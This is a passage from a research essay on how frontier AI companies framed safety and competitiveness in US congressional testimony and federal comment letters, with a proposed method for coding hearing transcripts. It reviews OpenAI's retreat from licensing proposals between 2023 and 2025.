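But Altman did not make that distinction in 2025, although the exchanges with Cruz and Schatz gave him two chances. A licence required before a model's release is a form of prior approval, so a witness who still wanted one had good reason to mention the exception. He might still have supported licensing but judged it unwise to reopen the subject in front of Cruz. For a lawmaker counting on OpenAI's support, the result would be much the same as if he had changed his mind.

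Altman's forecasts make his silence on licensing harder to explain. In 2023 he argued for licensing because AGI was approaching, though he said it might take a long time. In 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He also recalled that his co-founder Greg Brockman had told an earlier Cruz hearing, in 2016, that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. By his 2023 reasoning, a licensing agency had become more urgent. Altman did call AGI a weakly defined term, and he may have come to think it less dangerous, but he didn't give either as a reason for dropping the proposal.

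Between 2023 and 2025, Altman changed his position on whether government or industry should act first on standards. This change depends less on Cruz's wording than the others do, because Cruz had not asked him who should write standards. In 2023 Altman wanted a public agency to hold models to safety standards and withhold permission from those that failed, and he told Ossoff that it was up to Congress to decide which capabilities should trigger a licence. In 2025 he wanted the industry to work out the standards and the government, at most, to make them official.

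### Explanations for the change

Altman offered one explanation, telling Schatz that he had become more afraid of policy going too far "as I have learned more about how the world works." He named no event, law or piece of evidence that had changed his mind, so the claim is hard to check.

Commentators tended to focus on the audience instead. Lima-Strong saw a "notable shift in posture" among some industry leaders, including Altman, and Tech Brew noted that another party was now in power. In thezvi's blog post *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Peter Wildeford observed that the discussion had moved from reining in AI to building it out. The post also includes a guess that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

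The change of party explains only part of this. The senators who drew the firmest answers on licensing from Altman in 2023 were Republicans, and Graham pressed hardest for an agency. By 2025 a Democrat was assuring the witnesses that nobody wanted preapproval. Attitudes had changed in both parties, at least among the members who attended.

The mood also doesn't explain everything Altman said. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat in 2025, asked all four witnesses whether the country needed NIST, the federal standards agency, to set standards. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Smith of Microsoft said yes. Altman said he did not think it was needed, though it could be helpful. One short answer is weak evidence, but the other witnesses' answers show that a company witness could agree with Cantwell on this point without any obvious trouble from Cruz.

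Smith's change is about as large as Altman's and has attracted less comment. In 2023 he had supported licences for the most advanced models. In 2025, when Cruz asked the other witnesses about prior approval, Smith agreed with Altman and warned that "preapproval requirements including at state levels" would slow innovation. Like Altman, he had moved away from the rule that would have given the government a veto. He still favoured measures that would not give it one, which were federal adoption of standards and, in general, labels on AI-generated images, video and audio.

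This fits the explanation that companies avoid rules that bind them, but it doesn't test that explanation well. No licensing bill was close to passing in either year, so neither man was withdrawing support as a vote approached. State legislation had come closer, and Cruz and Smith both brought it up. Licensing may have become awkward for companies to defend once states were writing their own rules.

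### China as an argument for different remedies

In 2025 the witnesses agreed that China was the rival but disagreed about how to respond. Smith told the Commerce Committee that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. His example was Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which used subsidies to spread its equipment through developing countries before American firms could respond. He asked for faster permits, more electricians and a more permissive export policy. He opposed the Biden administration's caps on AI chip shipments to countries such as Poland, India and Israel, but supported security standards for the data centres that received the chips.

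Su similarly wrote that partners who could not get American technology would adopt alternatives that might be less advanced but would mature over time. Intrator said that differing state rules would put American companies at a disadvantage and burden newer ones like his the most.

Seven weeks later Clark, again speaking for Anthropic, testified to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He also wanted America to win, but he asked for tighter controls on chip exports and more government capacity to test models for national security risks. He argued that getting to powerful AI first would not be enough if the systems were unsafe.

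Clark asked for safety testing even before a Republican-led committee on China, which is about as good a setting for a pure competitiveness framing as Congress offers. So a company could adapt to its audience without dropping its request. The proposal for tighter chip controls is less informative than the request for testing, which would apply to Anthropic's own models. Chip controls were welcome to that committee, hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and cost Anthropic much less than AMD or Nvidia because Anthropic doesn't sell chips.

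Altman, Smith and Clark all combined safety and competitiveness in their 2025 testimony, but they connected the two differently. Altman put the American lead first, arguing that it would keep AI democratic. Smith argued that other countries would use American AI only if they trusted it, so responsible conduct would help win customers. He left that conduct to the companies. Clark treated safety as a condition of winning, and he was the only one of the three to ask for government checks on frontier models. Coding all three simply as "combined" would hide that difference.

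### The thin record for 2026

There is little published record of testimony by frontier companies in 2026. The company witness described in Bloomberg Government's report on the March House subcommittee hearing about AI and robotics came from Scale AI, which supplies training data and software to model developers. The frontier companies' policy goals that year are easier to see outside congressional hearings. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois law on outside audits.

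Publication delays may explain some of this gap. The government did not print the record of Altman's first hearing until 2024, and records of the 2026 hearings may take as long. Even if few witnesses from frontier companies testified, that would not prove that the companies were avoiding Congress, because committees choose whom to invite.

The gap makes the shift harder to study because companies' support for binding rules returned in 2026. If Altman had gone back to the Senate, a request for licences would have made his 2025 answer look more like deference to one chairman, while repeating that answer with a federal law in prospect would have made it look more like resistance to any binding rule. Endorsements and blog posts can't settle the question as well, since nobody can interrupt them with a follow-up question as Schatz did. Any trend in frontier-company testimony from 2019 to 2026 would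 therefore be based mostly on 2023 and 2025, and the change between those years would depend heavily on two committee chairmen.

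## Studies that code hearing transcripts, and the design of a full one

Close reading of Altman's two hearings shows what prompted his words, but the reader chooses which sentences to quote. A critic of OpenAI and one of its lobbyists could each write an accurate account of his testimony and reach opposite conclusions. Coding the transcripts limits the freedom to choose, because a researcher divides the text into pieces, writes rules for sorting them into categories, and then sorts every piece.

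### Leach's six hearings

Leach analyzed six Senate hearings with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach listed the witnesses by the interest they represented, marked statements in the testimony (most of them about three lines long), and grouped these into themes. While doing this, Leach wrote memos on the shared understandings of AI that came up, and found three.

One claim was that AI will bring enormous benefits, most of them still in the future. Company witnesses often said this, but so did Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the open letter calling for a pause. He valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. At the first hearing, Senator Durbin said he had heard of AI's "enormous" potential and listed examples.

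Another belief was that AI is inevitable. Dally of Nvidia said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Booker used the same metaphor. Blumenthal compared AI development to a gold rush and doubted that any pause would happen. Leach thinks this belief makes legislating easier, because nobody has to solve the problems caused by something that can't be stopped.

Leach calls the last theme AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building technology that carries American values. Rijul Gupta, who runs Deep Media, warned the subcommittee against copying China's "state-driven" regulation, though he agreed something needed to be done. Senator Chris Coons worried that China wanted AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies.

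Leach concludes that industry witnesses invoked these ideas and senators took them up. The quotations support this only in part. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally mentioned it at the third, in September, so Booker can't have got it from Dally. Coons also spoke at the first hearing, before Gupta testified. He might have been responding to Altman, who linked American leadership to democratic values in his opening statement that day, but he might equally have arrived with the idea. To show influence, a study would have to code the senators' words as carefully as the witnesses' and record who said what first.

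Leach also sees a contradiction between the claim that AI is unstoppable and the claim that regulation could easily stifle it. I doubt this would trouble many company witnesses.

The companies could answer that no country can stop AI worldwide but the United States could lose its lead, so rules that slow only American companies would give up that lead without preventing the technology. This usual competitiveness framing is consistent, whether or not its premises are true.

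The larger problem is that none of the three themes covers requests for safety rules, though Altman asked this subcommittee for licences and Amodei asked it for mandatory tests. The AI nationalism theme, meanwhile, is broad enough to include Gupta's warning about China, Montgomery's request for regulation of particular uses, and Altman's remark that new laws should not stop smaller companies from innovating. Another reader might have coded Altman's remark under the design of licences, since he was arguing for lighter rules on small developers.

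The methods section describes no second coder, so it is unknown whether another reader would have agreed with Leach. It also gives no counts, so a theme that Leach calls frequent could have appeared in 20 statements or 200. Leach also used theory to guide the search, looking for familiar ideas of technological progress and industry-dominated accounts of the public interest. This is a reasonable way to find examples, but it doesn't reliably show how common they are.

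The paper also counts its witnesses inconsistently, giving 21 in the methods section and appendix but describing industry representatives in the findings as "ten of sixteen participants". The appendix labels eight of the 21 as technology industry only and five others as partly or formerly in the industry. Only three of the 21 (Altman, Amodei and Smith) spoke for companies building frontier models. Because all six hearings took place in one Congress, under one subcommittee chairman, they can't show whether anyone's framing changed.

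### The precedent in privacy hearings

Privacy offers a longer comparison. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), which Leach quotes, the legal scholar Ari Waldman reported that technology executives had "pushed the discourse of privacy-as-control every time" in more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings from 2015 to 2020. Privacy-as-control means that people choose what to disclose, when and to whom, so a company can satisfy it with a consent form and go on collecting data. Waldman argues that executives could therefore honestly say they cared about privacy while doing little to protect it. He also found that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer privacy, often incorporated industry practices into its guidance.

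Something similar could happen with AI safety if "safety" came to mean whatever tests a company already runs. Altman's written replies of 2025 lean toward that meaning, since they answer questions about public standards by describing OpenAI's own practices.

The committee's choice of witnesses may explain some of the consistency that Waldman found. In September 2018 it held a privacy hearing with witnesses from AT&T, Apple, Amazon, Charter, Google and Twitter, and none from consumer groups. According to the digital-rights group EFF (2018), all six companies supported a federal law that would preempt California's new privacy act. So companies were already asking Congress for regulation and for relief from a state law at the same time. Republicans also controlled the Senate throughout the period Waldman studied, so his hearings, like Leach's, can't show how executives would have spoken under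 a chairman from the other party.

### What the transcript collections make possible

Two public datasets would save a researcher much of the work of collecting hearings. Hiray, Liu and colleagues describe the larger one in *CoCoHD* (2024). It has records of 32,697 hearings held by 86 committees between January 1997 and January 2024, nearly all with transcripts. The records list witnesses, prepared statements and the numbers of any bills discussed, so a researcher could find every hearing at which Microsoft testified, for example, and see which bills the committee was considering.

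Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, split the transcripts of 16,130 hearings into more than three million utterances and paired questions with answers, so researchers can compare what witnesses said with what they were asked. They also trained software to guess a questioner's party from the wording of the question. It was right 59% of the time overall, only eight points better than always guessing the larger party, but more than 70% of the time in some committees. Witnesses who repeat a questioner's terms may therefore be more likely to repeat partisan wording in some committees than in others.

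The software makes mistakes that a study of company framing would have to account for. Rudra and colleagues checked 5,000 utterances by hand and found errors in 302. In 226 of those, the software had merged separate utterances, which can attribute a senator's words to an executive. The labelling of utterances as questions or answers was about 87% accurate.

Neither dataset covers the most relevant years. C-QUERI draws on the transcripts available in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, and CoCoHD ends sixteen months before Altman's second Senate hearing. CoCoHD also has gaps, including for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Hiray and colleagues found no transcripts from 2021 or 2022 and only a few from 2023.

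Researchers could use the published code to extend both datasets, but they would have to wait for the official transcripts. Rudra and colleagues put the delay at two months to two years. The print file of the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2024) is dated sixteen months after the hearing. In the meantime, researchers could find passages in unofficial transcripts and check them against the recordings. Leach used transcripts from the news site Tech Policy Press for three of the six hearings.

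### Choosing the texts and dividing them up

A full study would cover every appearance before Congress from 2019 to 2026 by a company that builds frontier models, whether or not it made the news. It would add chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD for comparison, since export controls affect them more directly than rules on models do. For each hearing, coders would separate the written statement, the spoken opening, the answers and any later written replies, since these differed so much in Altman's 2025 testimony.

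Counting keywords can mislead because words change their meaning, though it would take much less work than reading passages. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* found a surge in OpenAI's use of "policy" in 2017 and 2018, when the word mostly referred to the rule a trained program uses to choose its actions. It came to refer mostly to governance only later, so a keyword count would have shown OpenAI turning to public policy several years too early.

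The best unit to code is probably a passage of about three sentences. Pérez-Urbina coded single sentences, which suits a search for particular expressions of faith in technology. But witnesses who combine the two framings often describe a danger in one sentence and bring in China in another. A whole statement is too long, because nearly all mention both safety and competition. Irani, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates*, built software that examines every run of three consecutive sentences in a hearing and, where runs overlap, keeps the one most likely to contain an argument. Coders could use it to propose passages and then adjust the boundaries themselves.

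Sentences in CoCoHD average about 21 words, so a long appearance of 6,000 words would contain roughly 95 three-sentence passages. Many would be thanks, biography or technical explanation. Hiray and colleagues labelled 1,000 sentences that mentioned energy for their attitude to fossil fuels, and 684 were neutral or irrelevant. If AI testimony were similar, about 30 of the 95 passages would have a clear framing.

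### Writing the codebook

It would be convenient to borrow an existing codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for doubtful cases. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on federal regulations and used a language model to assign claims from them to one of 12 frames: health, safety, economic, legal, scientific, environmental, equity, religious or moral, national security, procedural, other and unknown. The list works well for comparing groups across many agencies. Industry comments were 63% economic and 2% about safety, which suggests that businesses ordinarily talk about costs and markets when they address regulators.

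It fits AI testimony badly, though. The economic frame includes competitiveness along with costs and jobs, and foreign threats belong to national security, so a warning that a rule will hand the lead to China could go under either. Safety covers accidents, workers and products, so a coder would have to choose between safety, health and national security for a claim that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Each claim also gets only one frame, so coders can't record combined framings. Spangher and colleagues accept that this suppresses secondary frames because it allows clean comparisons. That is sensible for their purpose, but a study of how companies shift between safety and competitiveness may need those secondary frames.

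A study of company testimony needs only four codes for framing: safety, competitiveness, combined and neither. Most of the work is deciding how to code the doubtful cases, such as these.

| Passage | Difficulty | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Google (2025) describes a global AI competition whose outcome policy decisions will determine | It names no rival and no rule | Competitiveness, with no remedy stated |
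| Amodei (2023) says a pause would hand AI's power to adversaries | The same statement asks for mandatory tests | Combined; code the request for tests in its own passage |
| Anthropic (2025) mentions China's efforts to build AI with military uses | China could be a danger or a competitor | Safety if the passage is about harm, competitiveness if it is about losing the lead |
| OpenAI (2025) says its work with a government testing institute could protect security and strengthen competitiveness | Both ideas appear, but neither depends on the other | A main and a secondary code, and not combined |
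| Altman (2025) agrees that prior approval would be "disastrous" | The senator supplied the framing | Competitiveness, marked as taken from the question |

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the Google and Anthropic lines, both from submissions on the White House's AI Action Plan, as examples of race language. Under the rules above, the Anthropic line might not count as race language.

Coders should record the proposed remedy separately from the framing, using categories such as no rule, voluntary commitments, disclosure, outside audits, pre-release approval and preemption. In the parliamentary speeches studied in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, members who described AI as a threat to workers mostly wanted regulation, and those who saw an opportunity mostly wanted investment. The link between framing and remedy may be much weaker in company testimony, where a witness could describe frightening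 risks and offer only the company's own usage policies.

Each answer also needs a code for the framing of the question. A coder would then note whether the witness accepted that framing, replaced it or raised something the questioner had not mentioned. Questions are often really assertions, as Cruz's about prior approval was, so coders can't rely on question marks. The most informative passages would be those in which a witness went against the question's framing, as Clark did when he asked a committee on China for safety tests.

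The coders should also know as little as possible about the speaker. The language model that coded the speeches for *Meeting the Coming Wave* saw the text and the instructions, but not the speaker's party or the study's hypotheses. Researchers could remove names and dates from testimony, but a coder may well still recognise a witness from biographical details, such as Altman's account of learning to program in an attic in St. Louis.

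### Checking that two coders agree

Suppose two people independently decide whether each of 200 passages has a safety framing. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Coder B: safety | Coder B: not safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: safety | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Coder A: not safety | 10 | 110 | 120 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

The two coders agree on 170 passages, or 85%, but some of this agreement would have happened by chance. Coder A chose "safety" for 40% of passages and coder B for 35%, so by chance they would both choose it for 14% (0.40 × 0.35) and both reject it for 39% (0.60 × 0.65), a total of 53% agreement.

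Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.32 / 0.47 ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most for rare codes. If both coders had marked the same 5 passages as safety and the same 175 as not safety, and each had marked 10 as safety that the other had not, they would have agreed on 90% of passages, but kappa would have been only about 0.28. Preemption would be a rare code, since a witness may mention it once in an hour.

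Kappa also depends on which passages the coders check. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, a human coder and the language model judged whether 538 speeches were about AI and work, and kappa was 0.947. It fell to 0.679 when a second human coder was used on 190 speeches chosen to include the hardest cases. That is almost the same as in the invented example, even though the question is much simpler than coding framing. A study of testimony should publish both figures, since most of the dispute about companies' motives concerns the hard cases.

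Having someone review existing labels gives weaker evidence than independent coding. In one of their checks, Spangher and colleagues asked an annotator whether the language model's labels were right, and the annotator accepted 97 of 102. They point out that this test was not blind. People tend to accept a plausible label they have already been shown. Hiray and colleagues had two people label every sentence separately and a third settle the conflicts, which is slower but better suited to a few thousand passages.

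Language models could still code the rest once people had agreed on the rules. A Google model might be biased when coding Google's testimony, so researchers would want to use models from several companies, including a company with no stake in American law, and publish the passages that the models coded differently.

### Turning the codes into a balance index

Each appearance can be summarized with the index (S − C) / (S + C), where S is the number of safety passages and C is the number of competitiveness passages. The index ranges from +1, when all framed passages are about safety, to −1, when all are about competitiveness.

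A witness with 30 safety passages and 10 competitiveness passages scores (30 − 10) / 40 = +0.5. If the same witness later has 12 and 28, the score is (12 − 28) / 40 = −0.4, a large fall on a scale from −1 to +1. If the passages were independent, the standard error of each score would be about 0.14, so a fall of 0.2 could easily be noise, but this fall of 0.9 is too large to be. Passages from the same afternoon are not independent, because a witness who has settled on a theme will keep returning to it, so the true uncertainty is greater.

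The index leaves out two things. The first is volume, since 3 passages against 1 gives the same +0.5 as 30 against 10. Pérez-Urbina accounted for volume by scoring each text on the difference between opposing codes per 1,000 words, and separately scored how evenly the text presented the two sides. Only the score per 1,000 words would add information here, because the evenness score is half of one minus the absolute value of the index.

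The index also leaves out the combined framing, which belongs to neither S nor C. If the first witness came back with 12 safety passages, 4 competitiveness passages and 24 combined ones, the index would still be +0.5, although the witness would now be arguing in most passages that safety and the American lead depend on each other. Companies spoke roughly this way in 2025, so any table of scores would need a column for the combined share.

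### Adding the dates of bills and the other venues

To test whether framing changes with the regulation under consideration, researchers would need to record, for each passage of testimony, which bills were pending, how far each had advanced, whether it would cover the company, and how strictly. They should do this before anyone codes the testimony, since otherwise they might judge a bill threatening because the company sounded threatened.

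*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores AI policy proposals on safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. A full study could use these scores to separate a bill about testing models from one about subsidizing data centres. But the scores measure what a proposal emphasizes, not how much it would bind anyone, so a mandatory audit and a voluntary one might score alike. The study would need its own scale of how binding each proposal is, running from voluntary commitments to pre-release approval.

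Comparing companies would help to separate a bill's effect from that of a new administration. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company covered by a bill moves from +0.5 to −0.4 as the bill nears a vote, while an exempt company moves from +0.4 to −0.2 over the same months. The exempt company's fall of 0.6 is an estimate of the change that would have happened without the bill. Subtracting it from the covered company's fall of 0.9 leaves 0.3, so only a third of that fall would be attributed to the bill. This assumes that the two companies would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if one sells chips and the other sells a chatbot.

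Testimony alone can't support many comparisons like this, because Altman's two Senate hearings supply only two dates, however finely researchers code the sentences. Researchers would learn more by applying the same codebook to the company's comment letters and its letters on state bills, and matching documents about similar rules written within, say, 60 days of each other. They could start with months when no relevant bill was moving, to estimate how much a company's framing ordinarily differs between venues.

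## Comment letters to federal agencies

A federal agency that wants comments publishes a single set of questions for everybody, whereas senators take turns questioning a witness and can each push the answer in a different direction. Readers can therefore compare a company's letter with the agency's request to see which words the company borrowed, and compare several letters to see where companies answered the same question differently.

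OpenAI offers the clearest comparison because it answered three requests for comment in three years, two from the Commerce Department under President Biden and one from the White House under President Trump.

### What the government asked

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, asked for comments on measures that could show outsiders that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy" (*AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, 2023). The agency spoke well of audits and impact assessments, and pointed to European and New York City rules that required them or soon would. Companies could respond that they preferred self-regulation, but arguments about competition with China would have been off topic. NTIA received roughly 1,447 comments (NTIA, 2023).

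In February 2024, NTIA requested public comments on open-weight models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model. In its notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (Federal Register, 2024), NTIA wrote that open models might help small businesses, researchers and people resisting authoritarian governments, but might also make it easier to run disinformation campaigns and fake intimate images. It invited ideas for regulation, "either voluntary or mandatory". NTIA received 362 comments, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*.

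NITRD's *Request for Information*, which a federal research coordination office issued for the White House in February 2025, was much less neutral. It sought the actions needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and aimed to stop "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. The law firm Mintz (2025) described the request as open-ended but noted that it named topics such as data centres, chips and procurement. During the comment period, Vice President JD Vance signalled that the White House would back away from "hand-wringing about safety" (Tech Brew, 2025).

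None of the three requests contained a draft rule, so a company gave up nothing by endorsing licences in 2023 or attacking state laws in 2025. The letters were not binding, but they stay on the record, and a company that reverses itself can expect somebody to quote the old letter.

### OpenAI's three answers

OpenAI sent its first letter, *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), four weeks after Altman's hearing. The letter is more specific about licensing than his testimony was. It supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. A developer might need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe, and licence holders might have to assess risks before release. OpenAI also suggested licences for the companies that supply computing power. It compared the idea to licensing in air travel, drug manufacturing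 and banking.

Most of the letter describes what OpenAI was already doing, such as recruiting outside testers and publishing reports on its systems. The company hedged the licensing passage with "could" and mentioned many open questions. It also wanted any new rules to preserve fair competition, but the letter does not mention China or state laws.

In its 2024 letter, OpenAI no longer proposed a licence, but it still used a safety framing (OpenAI, 2024). It described working with Microsoft to disrupt hackers linked to foreign governments who were using its models, which it could not have done if it had released the weights. This argument also supports OpenAI's business, which sells access to models it keeps on its own computers. OpenAI also said that developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a model should assess its potential for catastrophe and reduce any high risk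 before release. But it proposed no public authority to enforce this, and it praised the "voluntary innovation-friendly and science-first approach" of the US AI Safety Institute.

When OpenAI sent that letter, Biden was president, NTIA had explicitly invited proposals for mandatory rules, and Trump's return to office was almost ten months away. So the change of administration can't explain why OpenAI stopped asking for licences in its letters. The letter's narrower subject might explain it, although a licence to create very capable models would have covered open ones too. OpenAI may also have become less worried. It cited its own study, which had found that GPT-4 posed no significant additional risk of helping someone create a biological threat, and it considered the evidence on future catastrophic risks insufficient either way.

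By March 2025, OpenAI was opening a comment letter with quotations from President Trump's executive order and Vice President Vance. The letter presents AI as a contest with a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argues that every burdensome state law gives China an advantage in this contest, because state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones.

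OpenAI's letter still includes safety testing, but as part of a bargain. The company proposed a "purely voluntary and optional" partnership in which the government would test models on secure federal premises, help develop standards for national security risks, and share classified intelligence about threats. In return, participating companies would get liability protection, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. OpenAI cited SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, as an example of such rules. It acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

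The 2023 proposal would have let a regulator refuse OpenAI a licence, while the 2025 proposal would have made OpenAI's participation voluntary. This difference is larger than the change in vocabulary, and it would remain without the references to China.

### Five companies answer the White House

Carvão and colleagues quote extensively from the 2025 letters of Google, Microsoft and Meta, so these can be compared with the letters of OpenAI and Anthropic. The framing column below is a judgement, and readers could reasonably disagree about the letters that mix safety and competitiveness framings.

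| Letter | Main framing | Remedy asked for | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2023 | Safety | Registration and licences for the most capable future models | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, March 2024 | Safety | Developers assess catastrophic risks before release; voluntary work with government | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Competitiveness | Voluntary testing partnership, freedom to train on copyrighted work, wider exports to friendly countries | Preempt those on frontier model security |
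| Anthropic, March 2025 | Combined | Government capacity to test models, required tests if evidence of critical risks emerges, tighter chip controls | No request for preemption |
| Google, March 2025 | Competitiveness | Regulation in proportion to the risk of each use, published reports on models | Preempt those affecting frontier models |
| Microsoft, March 2025 | Combined, with trust as a condition of adoption | Money for the federal standards agency NIST, more government use of American models | No position in the passages that Carvão and colleagues quote |
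| Meta, March 2025 | Competitiveness | Support for open models and no export controls on their weights | Preempt |

Companies that shared a framing often wanted opposite policies, and their business models predict their positions better than their language does. Meta, which gives away the weights of its models, told the White House that restricting their export would "only serve to weaken U.S. interests". Anthropic, which sells access to its models, wanted export restrictions on certain weights to preserve the American lead. OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false one.

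In its letter, Google argued that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The passage was about foreign regulation, which Google wanted American trade policy to oppose, but the principle would apply equally to the licence that OpenAI had proposed two years earlier.

Anthropic (2025) also borrowed the administration's language, opening with support for American "dominance and leadership" and ending with the hope that America would remain "dominant over China". In between, it asked the White House to preserve the AI Safety Institute and disclosed that Anthropic's newest model showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. It also reported that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had answered most questions about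 biological weapons even when the malicious purpose was obvious.

Anthropic's request for binding rules weakened between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, Amodei told the Senate that more powerful models should have to pass safety tests before release. In 2025, the company wanted the law to require testing if evidence emerged of critical national security risks, and thought the government first needed the capacity to gather that evidence. A requirement to run a test is also weaker than a requirement to pass one. OpenAI's position shifted further in the same direction.

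Quotations from these letters need checking against the originals. Carvão and colleagues quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of a single frontier model could "collapse" the export control regime. In Anthropic's own copy of the letter, the wording is "could significantly harm."

### Counting the Action Plan comments

Several groups have classified the 10,068 replies that the White House published, mostly with language models.

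*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), attributes 9,313 of the replies to individuals. More than 90% of these were very short, negative and without policy substance, and around 95% concerned copyright. IFP also identified 721 replies from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them, of which 1,129 (about 24%) concerned infrastructure and 605 (about 13%) concerned evidence of AI's risks. Compared with other organisations, frontier developers favoured infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Anthropic's letter doesn't fit this average pattern.

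Carvão and colleagues discarded 485 comments as vague or off-topic and sorted the rest into 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller technology companies and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else. They used a Google language model to assign each comment up to two of six "worldviews", and also read 45 submissions closely. They classified OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationists, who want speed and few rules, and Microsoft and IBM as advocates of responsible AI, who favour trust and transparency but mostly through voluntary measures. Companies largely did not advocate for safety, with Anthropic as the main exception.

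Before choosing the Google model, the researchers compared its labels with those of an OpenAI model. The two agreed on the worldview about 85% of the time, which shows that the models applied the categories fairly consistently but not that the labels were right. The instructions given to the model are a bigger problem for studying framing. They listed the phrase "maintain global dominance" as a cue for accelerationism and an emphasis on American leadership in international competition as grounds for the label "National Security Hawk". Since the White House had asked how to sustain American dominance, a company could get either label partly by repeating the question. The researchers also told the model not to label such comments as responsible AI unless they clearly focused on fairness or ethics, even if they discussed managing risk.

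*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) uses topic modelling, in which software finds topics by grouping words that tend to appear together. Individuals were strongly concerned with AI's effect on their lives, and other commenters with its development. This method doesn't depend on a list of cue phrases, but a topic such as "security" could contain warnings about both dangerous models and losing to China.

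### The evidence in the letters

Companies know more about their models than regulators do, so one worry is that their comment letters will overwhelm agencies with technical material. Tran and colleagues tested part of this worry by counting the sources commenters cited.

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register for AI-related notices and kept 40 dockets (each the file for one proposed rule or request) from ten agencies. They included only dockets to which the government had responded, for example with a report or guidance. These dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals, then removed duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text. This left 2,664 comments, 709 of them from businesses.

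A Google language model extracted the citations. To check it, four people marked the citations in six comments. They agreed well on where each citation was (a kappa of 0.71) and perfectly on what kind it was. They then annotated 101 more documents individually, for a total of 4,813 marked passages. The model found between 81% and 90% of these, depending on the kind of citation, and between 80% and 82% of what it extracted was correct. It found only 65% of authors' affiliations, but the researchers needed these only where the government's records lacked them.

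Software also sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Where simple rules failed, a Claude model looked the source up online. The researchers kept only its confident answers, about half, and sorted the others by hand. When they checked 623 of the confident answers, 620 were right.

Longer comments cite more sources, so the study used a regression that compares commenters at equal length. It also accounts for some organisations commenting repeatedly and some dockets attracting more citations. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and the estimates for other types of commenter are ratios to that figure.

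| Commenter | Citations relative to a business, at equal length | Approximate number in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The differences between the last four groups were not statistically significant. But the gaps between businesses and both civil society groups and universities are large and hard to attribute to chance, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.83 to 2.95 and 1.74 to 3.32. Businesses also relied mostly on websites, citing 83% fewer research articles. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suspect a division of labour in which firms speak from experience and their associations make the legal case. If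 so, a study of company letters alone would miss some of the companies' arguments.

About half of business comments cited the company's own work, which was not unusual. More than half of all 779 commenters cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 included 10 businesses, 13 civil society groups and 9 universities.

In an exploratory analysis, Tran and colleagues found that 75 of businesses' 117 citations to their own research articles (64.1%) were to preprints, papers that had not been peer reviewed when cited. The share was 48.6% for civil society groups and 38.5% for universities. This might mean that companies were giving regulators unchecked claims about their own products, but preprints are normal in AI research, and commenters of all kinds cited them at similar rates overall. The researchers also write that businesses "most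 often refer to their own research", but in their data only 15.6% of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40.3% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses act as "issue advocates", who argue for a particular policy, while civil society groups are closer to "honest brokers", who widen the range of options. Citation counts can't really establish this, because a campaign group might cite nine papers that all support its position. The researchers did not record which policies a comment endorsed or how the commenter used a source. The businesses they studied include many companies that don't build AI models.

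The study measures evidence but not framing. OpenAI's 2023 letter would have asked for licences regardless of how many sources it cited. Still, a company that cites little can change its framing more easily, because it has fewer findings to explain away. Five of the seven footnotes in Anthropic's 2025 letter refer to the company's own publications or an essay by its chief executive.

### The company or the request

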